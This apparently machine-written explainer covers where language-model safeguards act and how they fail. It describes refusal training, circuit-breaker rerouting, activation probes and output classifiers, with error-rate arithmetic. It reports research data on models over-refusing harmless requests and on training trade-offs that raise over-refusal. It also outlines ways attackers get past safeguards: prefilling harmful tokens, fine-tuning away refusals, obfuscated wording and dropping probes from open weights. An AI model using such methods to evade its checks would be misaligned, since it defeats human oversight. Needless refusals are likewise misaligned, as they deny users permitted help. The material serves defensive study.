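# Where safeguards for language models act and how they fail: refusal training, circuit breakers, activation probes and output classifiers

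## Where a safeguard can act while a model answers

A language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer large ones to the public as chatbots and coding assistants. A model that can tutor a chemistry student could also help somebody make a chemical weapon, so developers add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help without interfering with ordinary use. Developers are mainly concerned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and attacks on computer systems.

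There are four main kinds of safeguard. Refusal training is fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) that teaches a model to decline harmful requests in its own words. Representation rerouting, the "circuit breaker" method of 2024, is also fine-tuning, but it changes the model's internal calculations instead of teaching it a reply. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads those internal calculations and returns a score for harm. A text classifier is a separate model that scores the words going in, the words coming out, or both. Developers combine these safeguards because no single one has proved reliable on its own. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind builds monitors because current methods of training a model to refuse are not robust enough.

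### One request, token by token

When somebody asks a chatbot how to store bleach safely, the software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through the model's layers, a stack of several dozen similar calculations. Each layer computes new lists from those of the layer below, mixing in information from earlier tokens. These intermediate lists are called activations. If each list at a given layer has *d* numbers, a prompt of *n* tokens produces a table of *d* × *n* numbers at that layer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer, or about 188,000 numbers per token. A probe relies on the information these numbers carry about what the text means.

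At the top of the stack the model converts the activations of the last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next. What the model supplies at each step is

*p*(next token | prompt, answer so far)

and the answer about bleach grows in this way until the model produces a marker that ends it. The weights, the values that training fixed, stay the same throughout. The activations are new for every text.

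A safeguard can act after the whole prompt has gone through the model's layers and before any of the answer exists. It can also act at each of the hundreds of tokens that follow, each of which depends on those already written. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) conclude from this, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, that an attacker has to keep control through the whole chain of steps, while a defender can break it at any of them. But most chat products stream the answer, showing each token as it appears, and no safeguard can take back a sentence that the user has already read.

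### What it reads, when it acts, where it lives

We can place any safeguard on this path by what it reads (text, activations, or nothing), when it takes effect (before the first token, during the answer, or after it), and where it is implemented (in the model's weights or in a separate program that runs beside the model).

| Safeguard | Reads | Takes effect | Lives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | nothing | mostly in the first words of the answer | the weights |
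| Representation rerouting | nothing | while the model processes the prompt, or during the answer | the weights |
| Probe on the prompt | activations | before the first token | a small program beside the model |
| Probe on the answer | activations | during the answer | a small program beside the model |
| Input classifier | the prompt | before the first token | a separate model |
| Streaming output classifier | the answer | during the answer | a separate model |
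| Exchange classifier | the prompt and the answer | before the first token and during the answer | a separate model |
| Review of a finished answer | the answer | after the last token | a separate model |

A model with refusal training processes the request without a separate component checking it, and its weights make a refusal the more likely continuation. Rerouting, the method behind circuit breakers, also works through the weights, but when it takes effect depends on the text. In one test by Zou and colleagues on a Llama 3 model, the activations shifted while the model was still processing the text supplied to it, before it generated any tokens. In a Mistral model given a different prompt, they shifted only after generation had begun.

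Probes can run before the model starts its answer or while it is writing it. Kramár and colleagues study probes that read only the prompt, so the result is available before the answer starts. *NeuroFilter* (2026) applies the same idea to protecting private data. A main motive is saving computation, since a filter on the input can stop an attack before the system starts generating a reply. Cunningham and colleagues also run their probe on every token of the answer, so it can stop the answer partway through.

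Text classifiers also act at different points. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses one classifier to screen prompts before they reach the model and another to score the answer as the model writes it. The second classifier updates its score at each token and stops the answer when the score passes a limit. Cunningham and colleagues later built a single exchange classifier that scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer in batches of tokens, using the prompt as context. A classifier can also check an answer after it is generated. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a classifier named Jev blocks prompts with high scores and lets the model answer or refuse the rest. Jev then checks the generated answer only if the prompt's score fell in a middle range.

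"Output-layer safeguard" is a poor label because it confuses what a safeguard reads with when it acts. People use it for text classifiers, in contrast to probes, which read the model's internal activations. But a probe can act mid-answer, when half the output is already on the screen, while an input classifier acts before there is any output, without reading the model's internals at all. Such loose wording is common. For example, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, describes one class of filters as wrappers around a model's outputs, then explains that they generally constrain the text while the model is still producing it.

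What a safeguard reads affects how an attacker might disguise a request. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends activation monitors as a key layer, arguing that they are often harder to bypass than text filters because they are tied to the model's own computation, while obfuscated or indirect wording can get past a filter that reads only text. This is a reason to expect an advantage, but its size has to be measured. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts can fail badly on very long ones. The timing of a safeguard affects how much harmful text gets out. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) measures detection delay alongside the usual error rates, since an earlier alarm exposes the user to less of the bad output and saves the computation needed to generate the rest.

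### Two things called a circuit breaker

"Circuit breaker" has two meanings in this field, and they belong in different rows of the table. In the everyday sense, it is a mechanism that halts a running system. US stock exchanges, for example, can halt trading when the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day, according to the government glossary entry *stock market circuit breakers*. Software firms have borrowed the term in this sense. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* lists circuit breakers among the ways to stop an AI agent, a model that takes actions through other software. The circuit breaker stops the agent automatically when it meets a set condition, such as reaching a spending limit on tokens.

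Zou and colleagues' fine-tuning pushes the activations behind harmful output away from their original direction, so the model drifts into a refusal or nonsense. No score threshold stops generation, so the model keeps producing tokens, but useless ones.

A developer who relies on rerouting alone also has no record that anything happened, and so cannot count the attempts, pass the exchange to a stricter check or investigate the account behind it. Zou and colleagues show that one can detect rerouting from the activations, and they suggest adding a probe that would then stop the answer and tell the user why. They also test probes that halt generation by themselves, as an alternative to rerouting, so both senses of "circuit breaker" appear in the paper. Their name for the trained method, "representation rerouting", avoids the ambiguity.

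### What the attacker holds

How well a safeguard works depends on who attacks it and what access they have to the model. Most people who try to get past a commercial model's safeguards can only send prompts and read the responses, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Researchers call this black-box access. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can read every activation, compute how a small change to the input would shift the output, alter the activations directly, or train the model further.

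Anyone can have white-box access to an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for download. Where a safeguard acts largely determines how easily someone with the weights can remove it. The person who downloads the weights also runs the loop that produces the tokens. A probe or a text classifier is a separate program in that loop, so this person can leave it out without any special skill. Refusal training and rerouting are part of the weights, so the downloaded model includes them, though whoever holds the weights can retrain the model.

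A business that builds a product on somebody else's hosted model can see only the text, not the activations, so it can add its own text classifier but can't add a probe.

Zou and colleagues worked with open-weight Llama and Mistral models and included white-box attacks in their tests. Sharma and colleagues, and Cunningham and colleagues, work at Anthropic, which keeps its models' weights private, and they asked people to attack through prompts. Success rates from these two settings measure different things, so comparing them directly would be a mistaken way to rank the methods.

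An attacker's knowledge of a safeguard matters as much as their access to it. In a static test, researchers run a fixed collection of known attacks against a safeguard and count the successes. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs attempts for that particular safeguard and can change approach after a failure. Static tests take few resources and are repeatable, so they suit comparisons between versions of a design. Cunningham and colleagues ran a static test with about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, keeping only those by people whose attempts had never gone into the training data. But such a collection predates the new safeguard, so it cannot show what those people would have tried next.

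Whether attackers adapt to a safeguard can change conclusions about how well it works. Kramár and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that adaptive attacks can get past most existing guardrails, and they say their own techniques do not much reduce the success of such attacks. Zou and colleagues caution that the attackers in their probe tests did not know about the probe or optimise against it.

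The usual measure in either kind of test is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain harmful output. A successful attempt must both get past the monitor and draw a harmful answer from the model, so the rate depends on the model as well as the monitor. A single success is little help to a weapons programme that needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get past the safeguards on the great majority of questions in a domain.

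### Error rates, and why most flags are wrong

A probe or a classifier produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Two kinds of error follow. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor lets through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. With the definitions in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026):

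miss rate = missed harmful ÷ all harmful

false positive rate = flagged harmless ÷ all harmless

Raising a monitor's threshold lowers its false positive rate but raises its miss rate. Either rate alone is therefore almost useless for judging a monitor, since one that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. To compare classifiers fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it flags 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then compare how many attacks get through.

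The false positive rate also depends heavily on which harmless requests go into the test. Hard negatives are harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues give the example of a question about how the intruders in the 2017 Equifax breach got in, which a security student might well ask. Jev, the classifier in the pipeline described above, blocked 517 harmful prompts from one standard set, and it also blocked 24 prompts from a set of safe questions that merely sound dangerous. (Even counting refusals takes care. In that study a keyword search recorded three refusals of safe questions by the unguarded model, and one turned out to be a perfectly good answer about pineapples joining political parties.)

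Because harmful requests are rare, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even when both of its error rates are low. Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 20 are harmful, and its monitor catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. That false positive rate is demanding; Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of all queries in a month's trial on real traffic. The monitor would catch 19 harmful exchanges and wrongly flag about 500 harmless ones, so only about 3.7% of its flags would be right.

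Psychologists call the failure to allow for this the base-rate fallacy. The share of flags that are right, known as precision, depends on how common the harmful exchanges are:

precision = (caught harmful) ÷ (caught harmful + flagged harmless)

Better detection barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If the monitor caught all 20, only 20 of its 520 flags, or 3.8%, would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.002%, which is about 26 times lower. The table varies the example, keeping detection at 95%.

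| Harmful exchanges per million | False positive rate | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05% | 19 | 500 | 3.7% |
| 20 | 0.38% | 19 | 3,800 | 0.5% |
| 80,000 | 0.05% | 76,000 | 460 | 99.4% |

The 0.38% in the middle row is the rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured on real traffic with their 2025 classifiers. The last row uses the 8% share of harmful cases from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that does correct for the base rate, though its base rate is far higher than the invented chatbot's. The benchmark counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of harmful cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. A monitor that just met both limits when 8% of cases were harmful would have a false positive rate of about 2.8%. On the invented chatbot, it would flag about 28,000 harmless exchanges and catch 15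 harmful ones.

Kramár and colleagues account for the rarity of attacks when choosing a threshold. They minimise a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. One percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of misses. But because attacks are rare, a single miss counts for far more than a single false positive. On the invented chatbot, one point of false positives is 10,000 people and ten points of misses is two harmful exchanges, so one miss counts as much as 5,000 wrongly flagged users.

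Whether 500 wrong flags are tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. If the flag ends the conversation, 500 people lose an answer they were entitled to. If it sends the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier, the system runs 519 extra checks per million exchanges, and most of the 500 people may never notice.

A monitor's 5% miss rate describes a single attempt. If one person makes 20 attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of passing the monitor, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because a person who finds an approach that works can use it again, and a developer can close an account that the monitor has flagged a dozen times.

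## Refusal training: a safeguard concentrated in the first words of the answer

A monitor usually watches a model that can already refuse by itself. Developers build that ability on top of a base model, which has learned only to continue text and which answers most harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning they show the model prompts paired with good answers, and where the prompt is harmful, the good answer is a refusal. For a prompt *x* and a refusal *r*, training adjusts the weights to reduce

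loss = −Σₜ log *p*(*r*ₜ | *x*, *r*₁ … *r*ₜ₋₁)

which makes each token of the refusal more likely, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Preference training works from comparisons instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers and training favours those that score well on a measure of what people prefer. Direct preference optimisation skips the scoring and shifts the weights towards the better answer in each of many prepared pairs.

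The loss covers every token of the refusal, but Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that training mainly changes how the model begins its answer.

### Comparing a model with its base

The study covered two base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and the aligned chat versions that Meta and Google had trained to refuse. The models were tested on the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, and GPT-4 judged their answers. The refusals were formulaic. Llama's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%.

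To find where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer to each instruction, written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards. At each position *k* in that answer they compared the two models' predictions for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*ₖ = Σᵥ *p*_aligned(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) · log [ *p*_aligned(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) ÷ *p*_base(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) ]

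Here *y*₍<ₖ₎ is the part of the harmful answer before position *k*, and *v* runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when both models give every token the same probability. Suppose there were only two possible first tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the aligned model gave them 96% and 4% and the base model 30% and 70%, the divergence would be about 1.0.

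For both Llama and Gemma, the chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's far more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. Further into the answer, the chat model predicted much the same continuation as the base model, which had no refusal training.

In a second, reverse test, the researchers gave base models, which had no refusal training, the first words of a refusal and let them continue. Without this opening, Llama's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and Gemma's to 85.4%. With "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, about as low as the chat versions' rates without an added opening (0% and 2.1%). With the shorter "I apologize", they were about 14%. Base models' training data contains many refusals, so they can continue one convincingly. Refusal training can therefore produce a model that looks safe just by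 making the first words of a refusal likely.

The usual training data does little to prevent this shortcut. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse mid-sentence. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what it would write after one.

### An answer that starts without a refusal

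Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. The probability of a harmful answer *h* is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

*p*(*h* | *x*) = *p*(*h*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*h*₂ … | *x*, *h*₁)

If training pushes the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1, the model never starts the harmful answer itself but is certain to finish it once given the first token. The real models were less extreme. When the researchers, who had the weights, supplied the first five tokens of the harmful answer, Llama's chat version continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Several families of jailbreak exploit this weakness by making a refusal less likely at the start.

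Light fine-tuning can remove refusals for a related reason. The researchers trained Llama's chat version on 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers. Its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The chat model had assigned very low probabilities to the first few tokens of those answers, so the loss and the resulting corrections were largest there. Training therefore changed the model's predictions fastest at the tokens responsible for most of the refusal behaviour.

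Harmless data can do some of the same damage. Ten updates on a dataset of dialogue summaries raised the attack success rate to 22.1%, and more than 600 updates raised it only to 25.5%. Qi and colleagues hypothesise that the cause is a mismatch in style. The chat model usually opened harmless answers with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the summaries had no such opening. Training the model to drop the phrase required large changes at the first few token positions, which may have disturbed the refusals too. The early jump in attack success fits this explanation. If a business customises a chat model with its own data, the results of earlier refusal tests may no longer hold.

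### Two remedies from 2024

The first remedy teaches the model to recover after starting a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. In half the training draws, the refusal came straight after the prompt, and in the other half it came after 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text. To preserve the model's usual behaviour, they mixed in ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers. After this training, the divergence from the base model stayed much higher at later tokens, and attack success rates fell in all three kinds of test.

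| Test on Llama-2-7B-Chat (HEx-PHI) | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Prompts optimised by computer | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Worst of many sampled answers | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Recovery training helped most against the failure that its examples had imitated. It gave little protection against deliberate retraining. Fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples still raised the attack success rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original chat version. It was more effective against accidental damage. After fine-tuning on the dialogue summaries, the attack success rate was 2.1% with recovery training and 23.4% without it.

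The second remedy protects the opening while someone fine-tunes the model. It multiplies the usual correction at each token by a weight,

*w*ₜ = 2σ( βₜ · [ log *p*_aligned(*y*ₜ) − log *p*_new(*y*ₜ) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model comes to favour a token more than the aligned model did. A larger βₜ makes it shrink faster. The researchers set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. If fine-tuning has already made a token ten times more likely, a further correction counts for about 2% of its normal size at the third position, but 89% at the twentieth.

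With this constraint, training on the 100 harmful examples brought the attack success rate to only 4.6% for Llama and 1.9% for Gemma. The models could still learn ordinary tasks, though somewhat less well. Llama reached 37.4% accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 41.7% without the constraint. Applying the strong setting to every token was even safer but cut that accuracy to 2.1%, so it mattered that the constraint fell mainly on the opening. The size of the first updates also had to increase gradually. Without this, training on the harmful examples brought the attack success rate to 29.1%.

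A company could impose such a constraint on customers whose models it fine-tunes on its own servers, but not on anyone who has downloaded the weights.

### Why training favours the opening

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the shallowness to a basic tendency of language models to continue in whatever direction the text has already taken. Once a refusal has begun, the base model predicts the rest of it fairly well. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor, so refusal training mostly changes how the model predicts the opening of the refusal.

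They prove this formally. Suppose that after some position the base model gives each next token of the training answer a probability above 1 − ε. Then the sensitivity of its predictions to a change in the weights is below *C*√(2ε), where *C* is a limit on how strongly the weights affect the model's raw scores. For ε = 0.01, √(2ε) is about 0.14. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, and extends from one update to many, provided the updates are small.

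The researchers acknowledge that the premise is an idealisation. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token did rise sharply after the first few positions and then level off, for both refusals and harmful answers. But they argue that probabilities of around 0.5 are high for open-ended text, and when ε is 0.5 the factor is 1, so the bound no longer guarantees any reduction. The theorem gives a plausible reason for the pattern but doesn't predict how strong it should be.

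The same tendency can also cause trouble later in an answer. Lyu and colleagues tested what happens when harmful text appears at a random point in an answer that began as a refusal. A Llama-2 chat model with further training on ordinary refusals went on to produce harmful content in 77% to 86% of cases, depending on the length of the harmful text. Recovery training in the style of Qi and colleagues reduced this to between 18% and 34%. (The version in this comparison always used 50 harmful tokens, where the original had varied the number, which may have weakened it.)

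Their method looks for the most dangerous of 32 random points in each refusal and trains the model to recover from there. This lowered the rate to between 3% and 6%. When the harmful text came at the very start, however, the method did no better than the older recovery training, and on Gemma-2-9B it did somewhat worse. Each method did best in the situation it trained the model for, which is a reason to be cautious about how well either would work against an attacker who adapts. Representation rerouting is another way to address the same weakness.

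### Detecting harm and acting on it

Token probabilities show when a refusal happens but not which parts of the model produce it. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) separates two steps inside the model: detecting sensitive content and routing what it has detected into a refusal. The motivation came from political censorship. A simple probe could pick out politically sensitive prompts in four models with 94% to 99% accuracy. Detection alone did not determine the response, since one model produced propaganda in 94% of cases while another gave accurate answers in 88%.

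Frank then searched three models for the components that connect the two steps, mainly among attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. In each model, one head in a middle layer appeared to act as a gate. It had very little direct effect on the final output, but disabling it made most of the later heads tested, which Frank calls amplifiers, push less strongly towards refusal.

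Disabling the gate does not stop refusals, though. Phi-4-mini, one of the models, refused 33 of 33 harmful requests normally and 32 of 33 with the gate disabled, as scored by human annotators. Disabling ten heads across several layers cut this to 8 of 33. A similar test on Gemma-2-2B, scored automatically, barely changed its refusals. The evidence that the models share an internal pattern is therefore stronger than the evidence that one can control refusals through it.

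If detection and routing are separate, a model can answer a harmful request even while its activations indicate harm, which a probe could detect. Detection can also fail. When Frank disguised the requests, the signal in Phi-4-mini fell by 88% at the layer measured.

The training method affects which components route prompts to refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models in three ways: with supervised fine-tuning, with supervised fine-tuning on answers that reason about safety before deciding, and with a preference method called ORPO. They swapped the activations of individual components between harmful and harmless prompts to find the components that affected refusal, which together are called a refusal circuit.

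In Llama-3.1-8B, plain supervised fine-tuning left one attention head with an unusually large effect, and that head worked against refusal. Training with reasoning shifted the largest effect to a feed-forward block, a part of the layer that processes each token separately, and ORPO spread it over several such blocks. The details differed in the other models, so they depend on the base model as well as the training method.

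Nguyen and colleagues wanted a refusal circuit that does not depend on a few components, can be strengthened without damaging the model's general abilities, and can be corrected with small edits. No method achieved all three. After plain fine-tuning, pushing Llama's activations towards refusal reduced its accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 35.5% to zero, while Gemma-2-9B's accuracy stayed steady. Some of the measurements are noisy. When an identical run of one Gemma model was repeated, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. All three models have only 8 or 9 billion parameters, and the circuits of large commercial models may differ.

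### Making the decision before the reply

If the first words of an answer largely determine the rest, a developer can try to train the model to start with better ones. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to begin every turn with a short assessment of what the user wants, then state whether it will comply or refuse, and then write the reply. They designed this method for conversations in which a harmful purpose emerges over several messages.

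Training is simple because the model states its decision. The researchers know in advance whether each practice conversation is harmful, so a rule can check the decision and reward the model when it is right, without a second model to judge the reply. They also tried a version that used a judge model and allowed a third decision, redirecting the user to something safe. The table gives results for the rule-based version. They include over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that the model refused, on two sets of hard negatives, XSTest and XSB.

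| | Llama-3.1-8B before | after | Qwen3-8B before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five attack sets | 59.9% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 93.4% |
| Safe replies, attacks written by people | 38.0% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 75.2% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Over-refusal, XSB | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

Instructing the models to write the assessment and decision, without training them to do so, gave only part of the safety gain: 66.3% for Llama and 71.8% for Qwen. The stated decision was essential. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama to write only an assessment, it did worse than the original model against the attacks written by people.

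Ma and colleagues also repeated the divergence measurement, comparing the model before and after training with the same instructions. The difference was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. They conclude that this removes the single point of attack that shallow training creates. That seems too strong, since they also found that overwriting the decision changes how safe the reply is, in both directions. The tests also replayed fixed scripts, and they list adaptive attackers as an open limitation. Even against these scripts, the Llama model replied unsafely to about four in ten of the human-written attacks.

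### The cost to harmless requests

On XSB, the share of harmless prompts that Qwen refused rose from about one in six to more than half, though Ma and colleagues describe the rise in over-refusal as modest.

How often models refuse harmless requests depends on the prompts used to test them. In *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), one language model wrote requests meant to sound dangerous but be harmless, and another tried to tell whether they were harmful. The researchers kept a request only if at least one model from a test pool refused it and a final check confirmed that it was harmless. This produced 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, including a test set of 1,100 that human annotators had reviewed. When the same group of models was tested on both sets, they refused an average of 40% of the FalseReject prompts and 12% of the XSTest prompts.

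Zhang and colleagues tested 29 models, and several of the best known did poorly. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half the prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%. These models are now more than a year old, and the prompts were selected for difficulty, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models needlessly refuse ordinary users today.

As with monitors, measuring both kinds of error on the same model is more informative than measuring only one. Nguyen and colleagues did this for each of their training methods. In the table, the first figure is the attack success rate on 2,000 jailbreak prompts, and the second is over-refusal on XSTest.

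| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| Preference (ORPO) | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Plain supervised training did badly on both attack resistance and over-refusal. In Llama, it lowered the attack success rate by about 8 points and raised over-refusal by more than 50. ORPO did better on both measures in all three models, so a method that resists more attacks need not refuse more harmless requests. The comparison is not perfectly even, because ORPO needed paired answers and therefore used a different set of prompts.

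Whether deeper alignment raises or lowers over-refusal therefore depends on how the alignment is deepened. Reasoning before the decision seems to lower it. All three of Nguyen and colleagues' models over-refused less with such reasoning than with plain supervised training, and over-refusal rose when Ma and colleagues removed the assessment from their method. Rewarding a model for refusing raises over-refusal, and in Ma and colleagues' full method this effect outweighed the reduction from the assessment. The effect of recovery training is less clear. Qi and colleagues report that their model's score on general instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%, but general instructions include few of the borderline requests that reveal over-refusal.

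The choice of harmless training examples probably matters more than depth. Ma and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful conversations and harmless ones, which came from a general collection of chats. Adding more of the harmless ones reduced over-refusal only slightly. Zhang and colleagues trained models on hard negatives, with answers that explain the harmless reading of a request and help with it while avoiding the harmful one. They report that this substantially reduced over-refusal without making the models less safe.

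## Representation rerouting: the "circuit breaker" trained into the model

Refusal training, including its deeper versions, teaches a model what to write when a request is harmful. In June 2024 Zou and colleagues proposed training the model's activations instead. People can phrase a harmful request in more ways than a developer can train against, but whichever phrasing succeeds, the model still has to produce the harmful answer. The researchers argued that the activations behind that answer do not depend on the attack, so a defence that disrupts them should also work against attacks nobody has invented yet. The developer would only need a good range of harmful answers to train on, which is easier to collect than every possible way of asking.

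The main alternative was adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model and then trains it to refuse the prompts that worked. Zou and colleagues objected that this often fails against attacks not used in training, and that it makes the model less capable. They assumed that harmful answers share internal states that training can find and change. They tested this assumption by training models on harmful text that contained no attacks, then attacking the models in many ways.

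### Two sets of text and a frozen copy

The training uses two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful text, whose activations should change. To make it, the researchers had a language model without safeguards write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They discarded any that closely resembled the requests in HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to use for testing. The retain set, whose activations should stay as they are, combined ordinary conversations with harmless requests from XSTest that resemble harmful ones.

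A model that already refuses well, such as Llama 3, needs more carefully chosen training data. When it reads a harmful request, its activations may be the ones that lead to a refusal, and rerouting them would damage that refusal. The researchers therefore added harmful answers with the requests removed. With no request to refuse, the model's activations should be closer to those it has after a successful jailbreak. The researchers also added refusals to the retain set to protect the model's existing refusals.

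Adding the answers without requests lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving the refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but also reduced the model's general ability, so the researchers kept them in.

Training compares the model with a frozen copy that supplies the original activations. Only low-rank adapters are trained. These are pairs of small matrices whose product is added to the model's existing weight matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, adapters of rank 16 contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Changing so little makes the training more stable and helps preserve the model's other abilities.

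At each step, both versions process a batch from each set. Training then compares their activations at layers 10 and 20, using one loss for each set:

rerouting loss = ReLU( cos( *h*_original, *h*_tuned ) )

retain loss = ‖ *h*_original − *h*_tuned ‖₂

The rerouting loss, which applies to the circuit-breaker set, is based on the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations, treated as arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The ReLU function then turns negative values into 0. The retain loss is the ordinary distance between the arrows' tips.

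Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, and the original model's activations for a piece of harmful text were (1, 0). The table shows the rerouting loss for several possible results of training.

| Tuned activations | Cosine | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 5) | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0 |

Training turns the arrow until it is at a right angle to its original direction, because turning it further doesn't reduce the loss. The arrow's length doesn't affect this loss. For harmless text, the retain loss penalizes any change in direction or length. If the activations moved from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the retain loss would be about 0.89. If they moved to (2, 0), which changes only the length, it would be 1.

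The balance between the two losses shifts during training. At step *t* of *T* the total is

loss = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) × rerouting loss + α(*t*/2*T*) × retain loss

For Llama 3, α was 10 and training took 150 steps. The weight on the loss that moves harmful activations therefore falls linearly from 10 to 5, while the weight on the loss that keeps harmless ones in place rises linearly from 0 to 5. Training took 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

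Zou and colleagues also tried pushing the harmful activations towards one fixed random direction, a technique borrowed from work on making models forget dangerous knowledge, but this did not train successfully on Llama 3. Choosing a new random direction at each step did work, but left an average attack success rate of 9.7%, against 2.5% for the right-angle version. The right-angle version specifies no target direction, which has little downside in a space of thousands of dimensions, where almost any random direction is close to a right angle with the original.

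### What a user sees

The loss trains the activations to leave a particular direction but doesn't specify what the model should write afterwards, so the output is often incoherent. In one of the researchers' examples, a Mistral model under attack began a harmful answer, then switched to meaningless text before revealing anything dangerous. When the researchers measured how often rerouted models refused, they had to look for nonsense as well as the usual refusal phrases. They detected the nonsense using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is.

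Rerouting also has no threshold, log or alarm, because no separate program scores the text. The developer sets the balance between stopping harm and disturbing ordinary use before training, by choosing the examples, layers, α and number of steps. If that balance is wrong, the developer has to retrain the model, whereas the operator of a monitor can move its threshold. A user who gets nonsense in reply to an innocent question cannot tell whether a safeguard acted or the model malfunctioned.

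### How the models did in 2024

Zou and colleagues applied the method to Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and tested both on HarmBench under ten conditions. They used a language model to classify each answer as harmful or not, and checked its classifications by hand. The table gives the attack success rates for six of the conditions and the average of all ten. It also includes a Mistral model that other researchers had adversarially trained.

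| | Mistral | Mistral, adversarially trained | Mistral, rerouted | Llama 3 | Llama 3, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
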